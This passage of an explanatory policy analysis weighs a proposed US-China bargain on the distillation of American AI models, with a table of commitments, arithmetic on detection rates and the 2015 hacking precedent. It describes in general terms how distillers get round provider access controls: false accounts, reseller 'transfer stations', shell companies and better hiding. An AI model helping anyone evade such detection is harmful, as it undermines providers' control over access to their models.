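| Close transfer stations that sell barred models | China | Test purchases from known sellers | Sellers move abroad or into private chat groups |
| Penalise AI companies that use false accounts | China | American companies send case files, and regulators report what they did | The files may reveal how the companies detect distillers |
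| Show an accused company the evidence before naming it | United States | Both sides record the notice and the reply | Agencies may refuse to share secret intelligence |
| Add no company to the Entity List for distillation while it complies | United States | The list is public | Congress could still pass a law that requires penalties |

China would avoid sanctions and could respond to evidence it has so far called groundless. The American companies would have fewer fake accounts to track down. Neither government would have to change its view of distillation, and the provider's contract would still govern cases where a company bought answers under its own name.

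Checking compliance would be difficult because American companies can count only what they detect:

detected exchanges = actual exchanges × share detected

Suppose Anthropic detects 5 million exchanges from false accounts in one quarter and 2 million in the next. If it catches half each time, the actual number has fallen from 10 million to 4 million, and the bargain is working. But if distillers have learned to hide better and Anthropic now catches only a fifth, the number is still 10 million. Test purchases help because they don't depend on detection. If investigators can buy Claude from 40 of 50 known sellers in January and from only 10 in June, access has become harder, at least through those sellers.

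An earlier agreement ran into the same problem. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies for commercial gain. The next year the security company FireEye found that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. An agreement on account fraud would be harder to enforce in one respect, because it would have to bind private companies as well as governments.

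The bargain would also leave a large gap if Chinese regulators closed only the false accounts, because distillers could then buy more of other people's conversations from resellers. Martindale considers this harder to stop than a direct attack. The bargain would have to cover anyone who sells conversations obtained through false accounts, and even then buyers could often say they didn't know where the conversations came from.

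The greatest political obstacle is that Chinese regulators would be helping to enforce an American ban on Chinese customers, a ban their own government calls unfair. They would probably want something in return, such as a legal way for ordinary Chinese businesses to buy American models. Anthropic would be unlikely to agree, because it imposed the ban in the belief that the Chinese state can compel any company to share what it has. The US government could not easily make that offer on Anthropic's behalf.

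Transfer stations are the most promising place to start. A reseller that offers Claude to the Chinese public is supplying a foreign model that Chinese regulators never approved, so the regulators could close it under their own rules without conceding anything about distillation. But closing resellers would mainly hurt programmers who want help fixing bugs, because a large developer can open its own false accounts or, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, set up a transfer station through a shell company.
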